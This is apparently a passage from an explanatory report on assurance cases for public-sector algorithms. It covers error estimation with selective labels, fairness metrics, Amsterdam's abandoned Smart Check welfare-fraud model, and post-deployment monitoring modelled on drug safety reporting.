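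Doing all 2,000 checks in one year would add about 38 claims a week to the 385 or so that the model holds each week. Reviewers can clear only 400 a week, so the queue would grow by about 23 a week, and before the end of the year some reviews would take longer than the 14 days that the agency promises in its assurance case. The agency could hire more reviewers, or it could drop the 2,000 holds with the lowest scores. If errors were as common among those as among all holds, the agency would miss 500 errors, find 40 in the random sample, and spare 1,500 people a false alarm.

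Audits also burden the people in the sample. None of them is under suspicion, and 1,960 of the 2,000 made correct claims. Elzayn and colleagues note that an audit usually freezes a poor taxpayer's refund, that postal audits are particularly hard on people who struggle to get documents or expert help, and that audits can deter people from claiming what they are entitled to. The agency should therefore pay the people in its sample on time, check their claims afterwards, and hide the payment status from the reviewer. It would lose some money on the 40 incorrect claims. It should also decide in advance whether to recover overpayments caused by honest mistakes, because recovering them would put a few randomly selected people in debt while thousands who made the same mistake kept the money.

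Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues warn that randomised experiments are often ethically impossible in high-stakes public services such as criminal justice and child protection. Releasing defendants at random could put someone in danger, and investigating families at random would be a serious intrusion. The objection is much weaker for benefits, where claims can be checked at random after payment without withholding anything from anyone. Random selection also spreads the burden of checks evenly, whereas a model's false alarms may fall on the same kinds of people year after year.

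### Estimates without random checks

An agency that cannot check claims at random may be able to estimate how many errors it misses by comparing its caseworkers. Suppose, before it had a model, the agency assigned claims to caseworkers at random and let them decide which to check. A lenient caseworker checked 1,000 claims out of 10,000 and found 150 errors. A strict one checked 5,000 out of 10,000 and found 220. Random assignment means both sets should contain about the same number of errors, so the lenient caseworker probably missed at least 70.

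The upper limit is much less helpful, because all 5,000 claims that the strict caseworker left unchecked could contain errors. To get a single figure, the agency has to extrapolate to a caseworker who checks every claim. A straight line through the two results gives about 308 errors. But if caseworkers check the most suspicious claims first, later checks will find errors less often and the line should flatten, so the true number would be lower.

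*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare a model with human decisions, a method called contraction. Adapted to benefits, the method would take the 5,000 claims that the strict caseworker checked and keep the 1,000 that the model ranks as riskiest. If those contain 170 errors, the model appears to beat the lenient caseworker, who found 150 with the same number of checks. However, the comparison gives the model some advantage, because the strict caseworker had already left half the claims unchecked, perhaps using information that the model lacks.

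Strict and lenient staff may also differ in skill, which can make such comparisons misleading. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives the example of judges who each decide whether 1,000 people are liable for negligence, when 600 of them were negligent and 400 were careful. The strictest judge finds 590 people liable and is wrong about 20 of them. The most lenient finds 510 liable and is wrong about 180. Suppose that being wrongly found liable raises a careful person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20%. Of the 400 careful people, 42 would later be negligent under the strictest judge and 58 under the most lenient. Comparing the two judges would suggest that strictness makes careful people behave better, although each finding against a careful person makes that person more likely to be negligent later. This problem undermines the straight line in the agency's example,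 but not the minimum of 220 errors, which relies only on random assignment.

Another approach is to state how different the unchecked cases might be and calculate what follows. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, do this separately for each kind of case. For the agency as a whole, let Γ (gamma) be the error rate among unheld claims divided by the rate among held ones. Then:

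overall error rate = (0.02 × 25%) + (0.98 × Γ × 25%)

If Γ is 0, the calculated error rate is 0.5%. If Γ is 1, meaning the model chooses no better than chance, it is 25%. Officials who thought Γ was between 0.2 and 0.5 would calculate an error rate of 5.4% to 12.8%. But the random check found an error rate of 2% among unheld claims, which puts Γ at about 0.08. Because the officials would have overestimated Γ, their calculated range would exclude the true error rate.

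Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 loan applications at an Australian bank. Only about a third of the applications became loans, and the bank could observe defaults only on those. They measured a credit score by the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability was 0.637 if applicants without loans were as likely to default as similar applicants with loans. If they could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default, it was between 0.575 and 0.705.

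The researchers also worked out how large the unmeasured differences would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The score's errors were larger for applicants on below-median incomes, and that finding stands unless applicants without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with loans. An assurance case could use a figure like this to turn a vague doubt about missing information into a specific defeater that people who know the applicants can discuss.

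More sophisticated statistics still require assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only bounds when decision-makers saw information missing from the data. A single estimate requires assuming that the recorded facts account for any link between selection and outcome, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected. An agency can guarantee both by selecting cases at random.

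### How many harm-free cases are enough

Severe harms are harder to estimate than errors because they are rarer. Suppose the agency follows up 2,000 randomly chosen people whose payments it held, and none of them has lost a home. If a proportion p of all held claimants lose their homes, the chance that n randomly chosen claimants all escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

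(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. With 2,000 harm-free cases, the rate could still be 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is 30 people a year.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the agency would need about 30,000 cases without harm, which is every hold for a year and a half. If one person among the 30,000 lost a home, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the agency would need roughly 47,000 cases to bring it back to 1 in 10,000.

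The rule assumes that the agency learns what happened to everyone in the sample, which is unlikely because people who lose their homes are hard to trace. If 20 of the 2,000 could not be found, all 20 might have been evicted, and the rate could be at least 1%, or 200 people a year. The agency also has to wait long enough for evictions to happen. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) treats delayed or unavailable answers as a normal condition of auditing a system in use. The rule also assumes that harms occur independently, but one payment software failure before a public holiday could harm hundreds of people at once.

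When a sample is too small, engineers sometimes combine it with earlier evidence. In Bayesian statistics, analysts start with a probability for each possible rate and revise these probabilities as results come in. A full set of starting probabilities is hard to justify, so analysts using conservative Bayesian inference make only one or two modest claims about the rate, then use the most pessimistic starting probabilities consistent with them.

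For example, experience at a similar agency might make officials 90% confident that a hold leads to eviction in no more than 1 case in 10,000. The least favourable reading of that statement puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. To calculate how confident officials can be that the rate is no higher than 0.15%, the method puts the other 10% just above 0.15%. A sample of 2,000 would be free of evictions 82% of the time at the lower rate, and 5% of the time at the higher one. After a clean result, confidence that the rate is at most 0.15% is therefore:

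(0.9 × 0.82) / (0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.3%

Confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 stays at 90%. In the worst case for that question, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above 1 in 10,000, and 2,000 cases cannot distinguish two nearly equal rates.

It is hard to justify the original 90%. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) covers robots such as underwater vehicles. It draws prior knowledge from the conditions the machine will meet in use and from tests of whether small changes to an input alter the model's output. An agency cannot use such tests to learn how likely a hold is to make someone lose their home. The nearest equivalent is another agency's record of a similar scheme, but the two schemes may differ in small ways that matter a great deal, such as how quickly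 they send emergency money.

### What a single case can prove

Many claims in an assurance case are universal, and a single interview or case file can disprove a universal claim. Such evidence is often dismissed as anecdotal only because the question is how common a harm is. The agency claims that every claimant learns of a hold on the day it starts. One file containing a letter sent to an old address, and a note that the claimant first heard of the hold nine days later, proves the claim false, whatever happened in the other 19,999 holds. The agency can check that the file is genuine and that the case falls within the claim's scope, but it cannot reasonably reply that the sample is too small.

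The same file proves that the failure has happened at least once, but not how often it happens. One case is not enough to estimate a national total, and officials cannot justifiably call it isolated unless they have looked for others. Few people who are harmed complain, so the number of cases on file is a poor guide to the number that exist.

A detailed file can also provide evidence about cause. Suppose it contains the date of the hold, a rent payment that the bank returned five days later, earlier statements showing rent always paid on time, and a landlord's notice citing that month's arrears. These make a strong case that the hold contributed to the eviction, even without a comparison with other tenants. The case would be weaker if the landlord had given notice before the hold began, so a fair investigator would also look for an earlier notice.

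Interviews that reveal no harm are weak evidence that none occurs, especially if the harm is rare. If a problem affects one claimant in ten, 22 randomly chosen interviews have a 90% chance of including someone who has experienced it. If it affects one in 100, the chance is only 20%. Researchers who want to know whether a harm can happen at all should therefore interview people for whom the system is most likely to fail, rather than a random sample. These might be people who asked for money on a Friday evening, who have no telephone or who moved house during the review. Cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common the harm is. But if a thorough search among them finds no harm, it supports the agency's claim more strongly than the same number of random interviews would.

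## Arguing that a system treats people fairly

Even if complete records showed the invented agency exactly who suffers its false alarms, it would still have to decide whether the pattern was fair. One in ten self-employed claimants suffers a false alarm each year, compared with about one in 90 other claimants. Officials could defend the gap by arguing that self-employed earnings vary and are hard to check. A self-employed claimant who waited nearly two weeks for her money could reply that her claim was correct. Researchers in Britain have tried to extend assurance cases from physical safety to disputes like this one.

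### From safety to ethics

Christopher Burr and David Leslie proposed "ethical assurance" in 2023, in which developers state an ethical goal as a claim and argue for it from evidence, as engineers do for safety. The Alan Turing Institute's Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) framework builds on this idea and includes free software for constructing the argument. In *Fair by design* (2024), Kaas, Burr and colleagues use TEA to sketch a fairness case for a medical system.

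Zoe Porter and colleagues at the University of York built a reusable template argument, called PRAISE, from four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts PRAISE at the top of a larger structure that also covers engineering. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

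| Approach | Top claim | How it splits | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical assurance and TEA | The system meets a stated ethical goal, such as fairness | Into narrower claims that define the goal for this system | Anything that suits the claim, from test results to minutes of meetings |
| Fair by design | A particular system is fair | By stage of the project, from planning to retirement | Fairness measurements, plus records of who took part and why they made each choice |
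| PRAISE | Benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected | Into benefit, harm and autonomy taken separately, then the trade-offs between them | Supporting arguments on each principle, and a justification for each trade-off |
| BIG | The use of AI is ethically acceptable, which includes being safe | Into arguments about ethics, the whole system and the AI model | Hazard analyses, safety requirements, model tests and independent audits |

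The medical system in *Fair by design*, trained on 42,000 patient records, predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Kaas and colleagues look for unfairness in how the system is developed and used, as well as in its predictions. For example, a hospital could treat its doctors unfairly by expecting them to learn the software without help, or by blaming them when it fails. They also want developers to justify choices that usually go unexplained, such as filling a gap in one patient's record with the average from other patients.

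Their example also shows how much evidence such a case needs. The developers judged the model by its overall accuracy and by a statistic that adjusts accuracy for chance, both defaults in their software. These measures don't compare groups of patients, so they don't support a claim that the system treats those groups fairly. Meeting minutes are also weak evidence, because they can prove that a diverse team met without showing that anyone listened.

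PRAISE deals with trade-offs separately because a system can do well on each principle and still distribute the results badly. One of its claims is that no group bears risk without benefit. The invented agency could argue that its checks spare some claimants a later debt, but claimants flagged by mistake gain nothing from the hold. Whether the agency satisfies the claim depends on whether it counts those claimants as a separate group, and measurement can't settle how to group them.

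The BIG argument connects ethical claims to numbers that engineers can test. In one of Habli and colleagues' examples, a satellite system that detects wildfires must raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month, because a false alert could send fire crews to the wrong place. A benefits agency could similarly require that a new model cause no more false alarms than its caseworkers do. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into requirements. They suggest one that researchers have tried on a robot that helps people dress. The robot has to monitor someone who is partly undressed, and it may also need to call for help.

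### What a fairness metric can support

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares how a model treats different groups. Developers like metrics because they are easy to calculate and give a definite target. But a model can be fair by one reasonable metric and unfair by another. Kaas and colleagues cite the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

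Amsterdam had the same problem with Smart Check, a model it built to select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measurements for the first version. A flag is "wrong" if the model selected an application that did not deserve investigation.

| Metric | What it measures | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
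|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with nothing to investigate whom it flags | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Share of its flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The first three metrics suggest that the model is harsher on non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests the opposite, since a flag on a Dutch applicant is more likely to be wrong.

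The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as being too concerned with the model's efficiency. But equality on the chosen metric rules out equality on another, because the two are linked:

false positive rate = false positive share / share of the group with nothing to investigate

About 53% of the Dutch applicants in these figures had nothing to investigate (13.70 divided by 25.86), compared with about 40% of non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought the false positive share to exactly 15% for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. Innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been more likely than innocent Dutch applicants to come under suspicion.

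Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. When the groups differ in this way, equality on every metric at once is mathematically impossible, but two gaps can shrink together. When the city corrected the model, the gaps in false positive share and false positive rate both narrowed, while the gap in false discovery rate widened.

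The city's choice is also more practical for an agency with selective labels. Officials can calculate the false positive share from the size of each group and what investigators found about the people flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, they must also know which unflagged people had nothing to investigate.

A system can be seriously unfair even when its false positive shares are equal across groups. The invented agency could equalise the shares for self-employed and other claimants by wrongly holding another 85,000 claims from people who are not self-employed, which would pass the test but help nobody. Kaas and colleagues make a similar point about developers who artificially select people from particular groups to satisfy a metric on paper.

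Biased investigators could also make a biased model look fair. If they find fault more readily with foreign applicants' papers, more of the flags on foreign applicants will count as correct, and the false positive share for that group will fall. Amsterdam admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. Passing a fairness metric therefore supports a claim only about one kind of error, between particular groups, as judged by particular investigators. The assurance case needs other claims to cover what a flag leads to, whether people can contest it, and whether the city should score applicants at all.

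### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and that up to 125 fewer people would face debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the text of a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

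The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to leave out facts, such as postcodes, that could stand in for them. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose predictions people can trace fairly easily. Smart Check gave each application a score and flagged those that scored above 0.56.

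The city described the safeguards in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms. One enforcement officer would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a member of another department would make the decision. Staff would receive training and written instructions to keep them from trusting the model too much.

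The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Smart Check wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

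The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Without that comparison, officials might have assumed that the model had learned its bias from the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more than others. It gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between a non-Western nationality and a high score. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often, and in an internal test it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

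The city corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in a letter that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

Such combinations are hard to test. Dividing applicants by sex, three kinds of nationality (Dutch, other Western and non-Western), whether they have children and four age bands produces 48 groups. The city's later pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, an average of about 33 per group. If the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, each group would contain about three wrong flags, too few to compare.

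Reweighting also ignores why a gap exists. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, Weerts (2026) explains that the same difference in error rates can have several causes. The model may predict less well for one group, the groups may really differ in what it predicts, or the labels may be wrong. More informative data could help with the first cause but would do little for the last. Nobody can tell from the data which labels are wrong, so equalising the error rates may help the right people only by luck.

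### The objections of the clients' council

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved of the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates.

City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Council members persuaded the staff to use fewer variables and to leave out age, but they still opposed the model itself and stopped taking part after six months. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that this made the algorithm disproportionate.

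At that rate, a model would score about 1,550 honest people to find 50 frauds among 1,600 applications. The city could reply that a caseworker already reviewed every application, so honest people were under scrutiny anyway, and that Smart Check looked for errors in general as well as fraud. This is a fair answer to the arithmetic, but it does not address the objection about rights, which the council raised two months before the city had any results from the first test.

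Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said everyone had been against the project. They may both be right, but strong feelings about being investigated are also evidence of how investigations affect people.

openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on the city's own research platform, presents Smart Check as an example of involving citizens. It describes the council's input as valuable but omits that the council wanted the project to end. A developer could do the same in an assurance case by citing three meetings as evidence that affected people took part. To prevent this, the evidence for any claim about participation should include what the participants concluded.

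### The live pilot

The city went ahead with the pilot in 2023, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Members of the elected city council learned of the project only in March, after years of work on it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said they were "being informed" and did not get a vote.

Smart Check failed both of the city's main tests. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked.

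The excess of flags has a likely explanation. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If the model's scores were accurate for a population in which half the cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would mean odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. In a population where only 7% did, the odds would be much lower:

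1.27 × (0.07 / 0.93) ≈ 0.096

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so the model could be flagging people who had a 91% chance of being in the clear. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess, but has no simple explanation for the new bias.

Chance may have contributed to the bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80) and 12.2% of the women (about 98). An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The evidence would be stronger if wrong flags were more common than 10%.

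The two accounts also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the old process. If it did, the city could not have compared the model with caseworkers on the same applications. Any comparison would have relied on earlier data, and the applicants may have changed since then.

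De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The register's dates imply a rate of 400 applications a month, so the extra time would have brought the total to about 6,400. Under the same assumptions as before, a sample of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 22%. The request was therefore statistically reasonable, although the city would have had to leave the model unchanged and wrongly investigate more people in the meantime.

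In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". De Koning's more cautious explanation, that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, fits the evidence better. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

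### Smart Check as an assurance case

The table below is a reconstruction. The city did not word the claims, but the evidence comes from the register and the journalists' investigation. The top claim is that Amsterdam uses Smart Check fairly when choosing which welfare applications to investigate.

| Claim | The city's evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A1. The city may use a model of past cases to choose whom to investigate | Impact assessments, and approval from the data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte | The Participation Council rejected it |
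| A2. Wrong flags fall about equally on different groups | The test after reweighting | The pilot defeated it |
| A3. The city investigates fewer people and finds more errors among them | The internal test of accuracy | The pilot defeated it |
| A4. Staff catch wrong flags before applicants suffer | A first check by an enforcement officer, with training and instructions | It depends on how often that officer overruled the model |
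| A5. Affected people helped to shape the system | Three meetings with the Participation Council | They changed the variables but could not stop the project |

The evidence against A3 was direct, since the city had promised fewer investigations and got more. A2 failed because the pilot removed the grounds for believing that the model was fair, even though it did not prove that the model was biased. Developers have to support the claims in an assurance case, so nobody had to disprove A2.

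The register entry contained a weaker version of A2. In it, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judged applications better than staff could. Both claims were still in the entry after its last change in September 2025, two years after the city stopped using the model. The city would have been more honest with anyone who looked up the system if it had published an assurance case with A2 and A3 marked as defeated.

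No pilot could have settled A1. Even if Smart Check had halved the number of investigations and shown no bias in any group, the council could still have maintained that a city should not score people who ask for help. Some objections to A1 depend partly on evidence. De Zwart, for instance, doubts that past data can predict what a particular citizen will do, and good predictions would weaken that argument. But he also questions whether judging people this way is legitimate, and more accurate predictions would not resolve that question.

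Weerts, who has studied these methods closely, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is a difficult question whether governments should use such algorithms to detect fraud at all. She suggests that preventing fraud might be better.

### Contested values as engineering requirements

One criticism of fairness patterns is that they make contested values look like engineering requirements. Once a team defines "fair" as a maximum gap in the false positive share, engineers can work on the gap, and opponents end up arguing about its size. People who reject the whole project have no obvious place to say so. IJmker worried that Amsterdam's "many protocols" had obscured political questions, such as what the city thinks of profiling, which she said "you cannot put into a checkbox". De Zwart complained that the city had used every tool that advocates of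 responsible AI recommend and still continued with "fundamentally a bad idea".

Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals in and around Dutch government. Several said explicitly that they should not be the ones to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and they felt that organisations sometimes left that decision to them. How a result is presented can also influence the decision. If 25% of one group and 30% of another are selected, a developer could report a difference of 5 percentage points or say that the second group's chance of selection is 20% higher.

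Supporters of the patterns can reply that somebody makes these choices anyway, usually without writing them down. Amsterdam had to choose a definition of fairness, and outsiders could criticise both the choice and the reasons for it because the city disclosed them. Kaas and colleagues want every such choice to appear in the argument with a justification that lay readers can follow. This reply works well for A2, where people who disagree about the metric still accept that the city needs one. It is weaker for A1, because writing down a disputed claim does not give a development team the authority to settle it.

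The patterns can also account for values, at least in principle. Kaas and colleagues begin their fairness case at project planning, before anyone collects data, and expect affected people to take part from then on. Habli and colleagues want the people affected, or their representatives, to understand and accept the trade-offs where possible. Amsterdam consulted the council before the first test but had no rule for what would happen if the council said no. PRAISE doesn't provide one either. A pattern that calls for acceptance should specify whose refusal, if anyone's, would stop the project.

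Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, raised a different objection to the critics, asking why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

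Chen's point is a good reason to test the same fairness claims about caseworkers in the same way, but a poor reason to accept A1, because the council objected to how the city treats welfare applicants in general, with or without a model.

It would be better if the development team did not decide A1. Elected councillors could vote on it before the city builds anything, after hearing from the people the system would affect, and the assurance case could then cite the vote, including the votes against. Councillors might object that they cannot judge a model before they know whether it works. The first Smart Check test partly answers this objection, since it produced useful evidence without consequences for any applicant. The city could have held a vote at that point, when the test results and the Participation Council's letter were both available.

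Councillors could also have considered other uses for the same skills. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied for it. Such a model would also need fairness tests, because it might overlook some groups more than others. But a person it flagged by mistake would receive an unnecessary letter offering help instead of a visit from an investigator.

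## Monitoring a system after deployment

Smart Check did well in Amsterdam's internal test but failed with live applicants within a few months. Medicines regulators expect surprises like this, partly because patients outside a trial are often older or sicker than those in it, so they keep collecting evidence for as long as a product is on the market.

### How regulators watch medicines and devices

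The cheapest evidence to collect is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient tells the authorities about a suspected reaction without having to prove that the drug caused it. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* describes monitoring these reports as an established way to detect signals. Statistical summaries for each drug-event pair help analysts decide where to look.

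Companies have firmer duties. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, 2025). Some reports are due within 30 days, or within five if the public needs urgent protection. Drug makers also send regulators periodic safety reports, in which they review the evidence since the last report and assess whether the benefits still outweigh the risks.

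In follow-up studies in England, researchers have identified all the patients who received certain new drugs and sent questionnaires to the patients' doctors. Unlike spontaneous reports, these studies don't depend on anyone coming forward, and they show how many people took the drug.

If the evidence is bad enough, the company recalls the product or corrects it while it remains in use. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), European manufacturers announce such corrections in field safety notices, which national regulators publish.

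Each of these has a rough equivalent for the invented benefits agency.

| Medicines and devices | Nearest thing in a benefits agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | Complaints, appeals, ombudsman cases, call logs, advice charities' cases | Somebody has to come forward |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Staff tell an outside body about any death or eviction that a hold may have contributed to | Staff may never hear of it |
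| Periodic safety report | A published account, every quarter, of holds, false alarms, waits and known harms | The agency reports on itself |
| Follow-up study | Calls to a random sample of people whose payments the agency held | People may not answer, or not trust the caller |
| Recall | Suspending the model, releasing payments and correcting records | Other offices may keep the old records |

The sources in the first row record harm to different people at different times. Call logs are the earliest, because a claimant whose money is missing will often ring to ask where it is. A clerk could record "no money for food" with a single keystroke. Appeals produce a careful verdict on one case, but a claimant may have nothing to appeal against until the review ends. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, can read the whole file, though usually months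 later. Advice charities meet people who would never complain to the agency. One eviction could appear in all of these sources, so the agency needs to match records by claim number before counting them.

### Reporting ratios

Suppose the agency receives 4,300 complaints in a year. Of the 300 about held claims, 12 mention eviction. Of the other 4,000, 40 do. Drug safety analysts would compare the two shares and call the result a proportional reporting ratio:

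(12 / 300) / (40 / 4,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

The ratio is uncertain because there are so few evictions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.1 to 7.5. Even at the lower end, complaints about holds seem to mention eviction unusually often, so somebody should read the 12 files and check whether each hold began before the landlord gave notice.

The ratio can't show how many held claimants lost their homes, or whether the holds were responsible. It compares complaints only with other complaints, so it can change even when nothing has changed for tenants. If a failure of the telephone line led to 4,000 more complaints, none about eviction, the ratio would double to 8. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists other distortions in drug reports, including duplicates, media coverage and legal cases. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses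 derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes comparisons between such ratios and relative risks from proper studies. The correlation was only weak to moderate, even for a restricted set of reactions, so the ratio is no substitute for a relative risk.

The agency also has to decide how high a ratio must be to prompt an investigation. This threshold affects how many real problems the screening catches and how many false alarms it raises, as *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* points out. A low threshold is useful only if somebody follows up on the signals. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that nobody had verified the vast majority of published signals of this kind, which left pharmacists unable to tell whether to take them seriously.

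A benefits agency has an advantage over drug regulators because it knows exactly how many claims it held. Twelve complaints mentioning eviction from 20,000 held claims is a rate of 6 in 10,000. If the other 40 complaints all came from the 980,000 people whose claims it paid unchecked, their rate is 0.4 in 10,000, and held claimants reported evictions about 15 times as often. The ratio of 4 was much lower because people with held claims complain more about everything. Even 15 is not a relative risk, because the model may have picked people who were already behind with their rent, and those people may be more or less willing than others to complain.

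### Harms that nobody reports

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported. The median was only a little lower, at 85%, in studies of particular serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 cases.

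If claimants report 5% of severe harms, an empty complaints file is poor reassurance. By the rule of three, no reports from 20,000 held claims is still compatible with a rate that would produce about three. At one report for every 20 people harmed:

3 / 0.05 = 60 people harmed

If holds severely harmed 60 people and each had a 5% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 5% chance that nobody did. If nobody reported harm, the upper limit on the number severely harmed would fall from 60 to about 20 if each had a 15% chance of reporting, and rise to about 300 if each had a 1% chance.

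Reporting is likely to be weaker in benefits than in medicine. A patient knows which drug she took, but a claimant whose letter says only that her claim is under review may not know that a model selected it. With DWP's advances model, the employee reviewing the request doesn't know either, so neither can report a problem with the model. The department would have to match complaints to referrals afterwards. Claimants may also fear the agency. The invented agency telephoned 200 of the 17,000 held claimants who had not asked for emergency money and found that 14 had gone without food or heating because they were afraid to ask. Others will not bother to complain once the payment arrives, because a complaint means more forms and little to gain.

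A missing payment, though, is easier to notice than a drug reaction, which can look like part of the illness. The 5% rate is therefore only an illustration for benefits, and the agency would have to measure its own rate as drug researchers do, by comparing the reports it receives with the results of a more thorough search. It could begin with the 14 people it found by telephone. If none of them had complained, the reporting rate for that harm would probably be below about 19%. This limit is very rough, but it gives officials enough reason not to treat the number of complaints as the number of people harmed.

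### What reports about medical AI leave out

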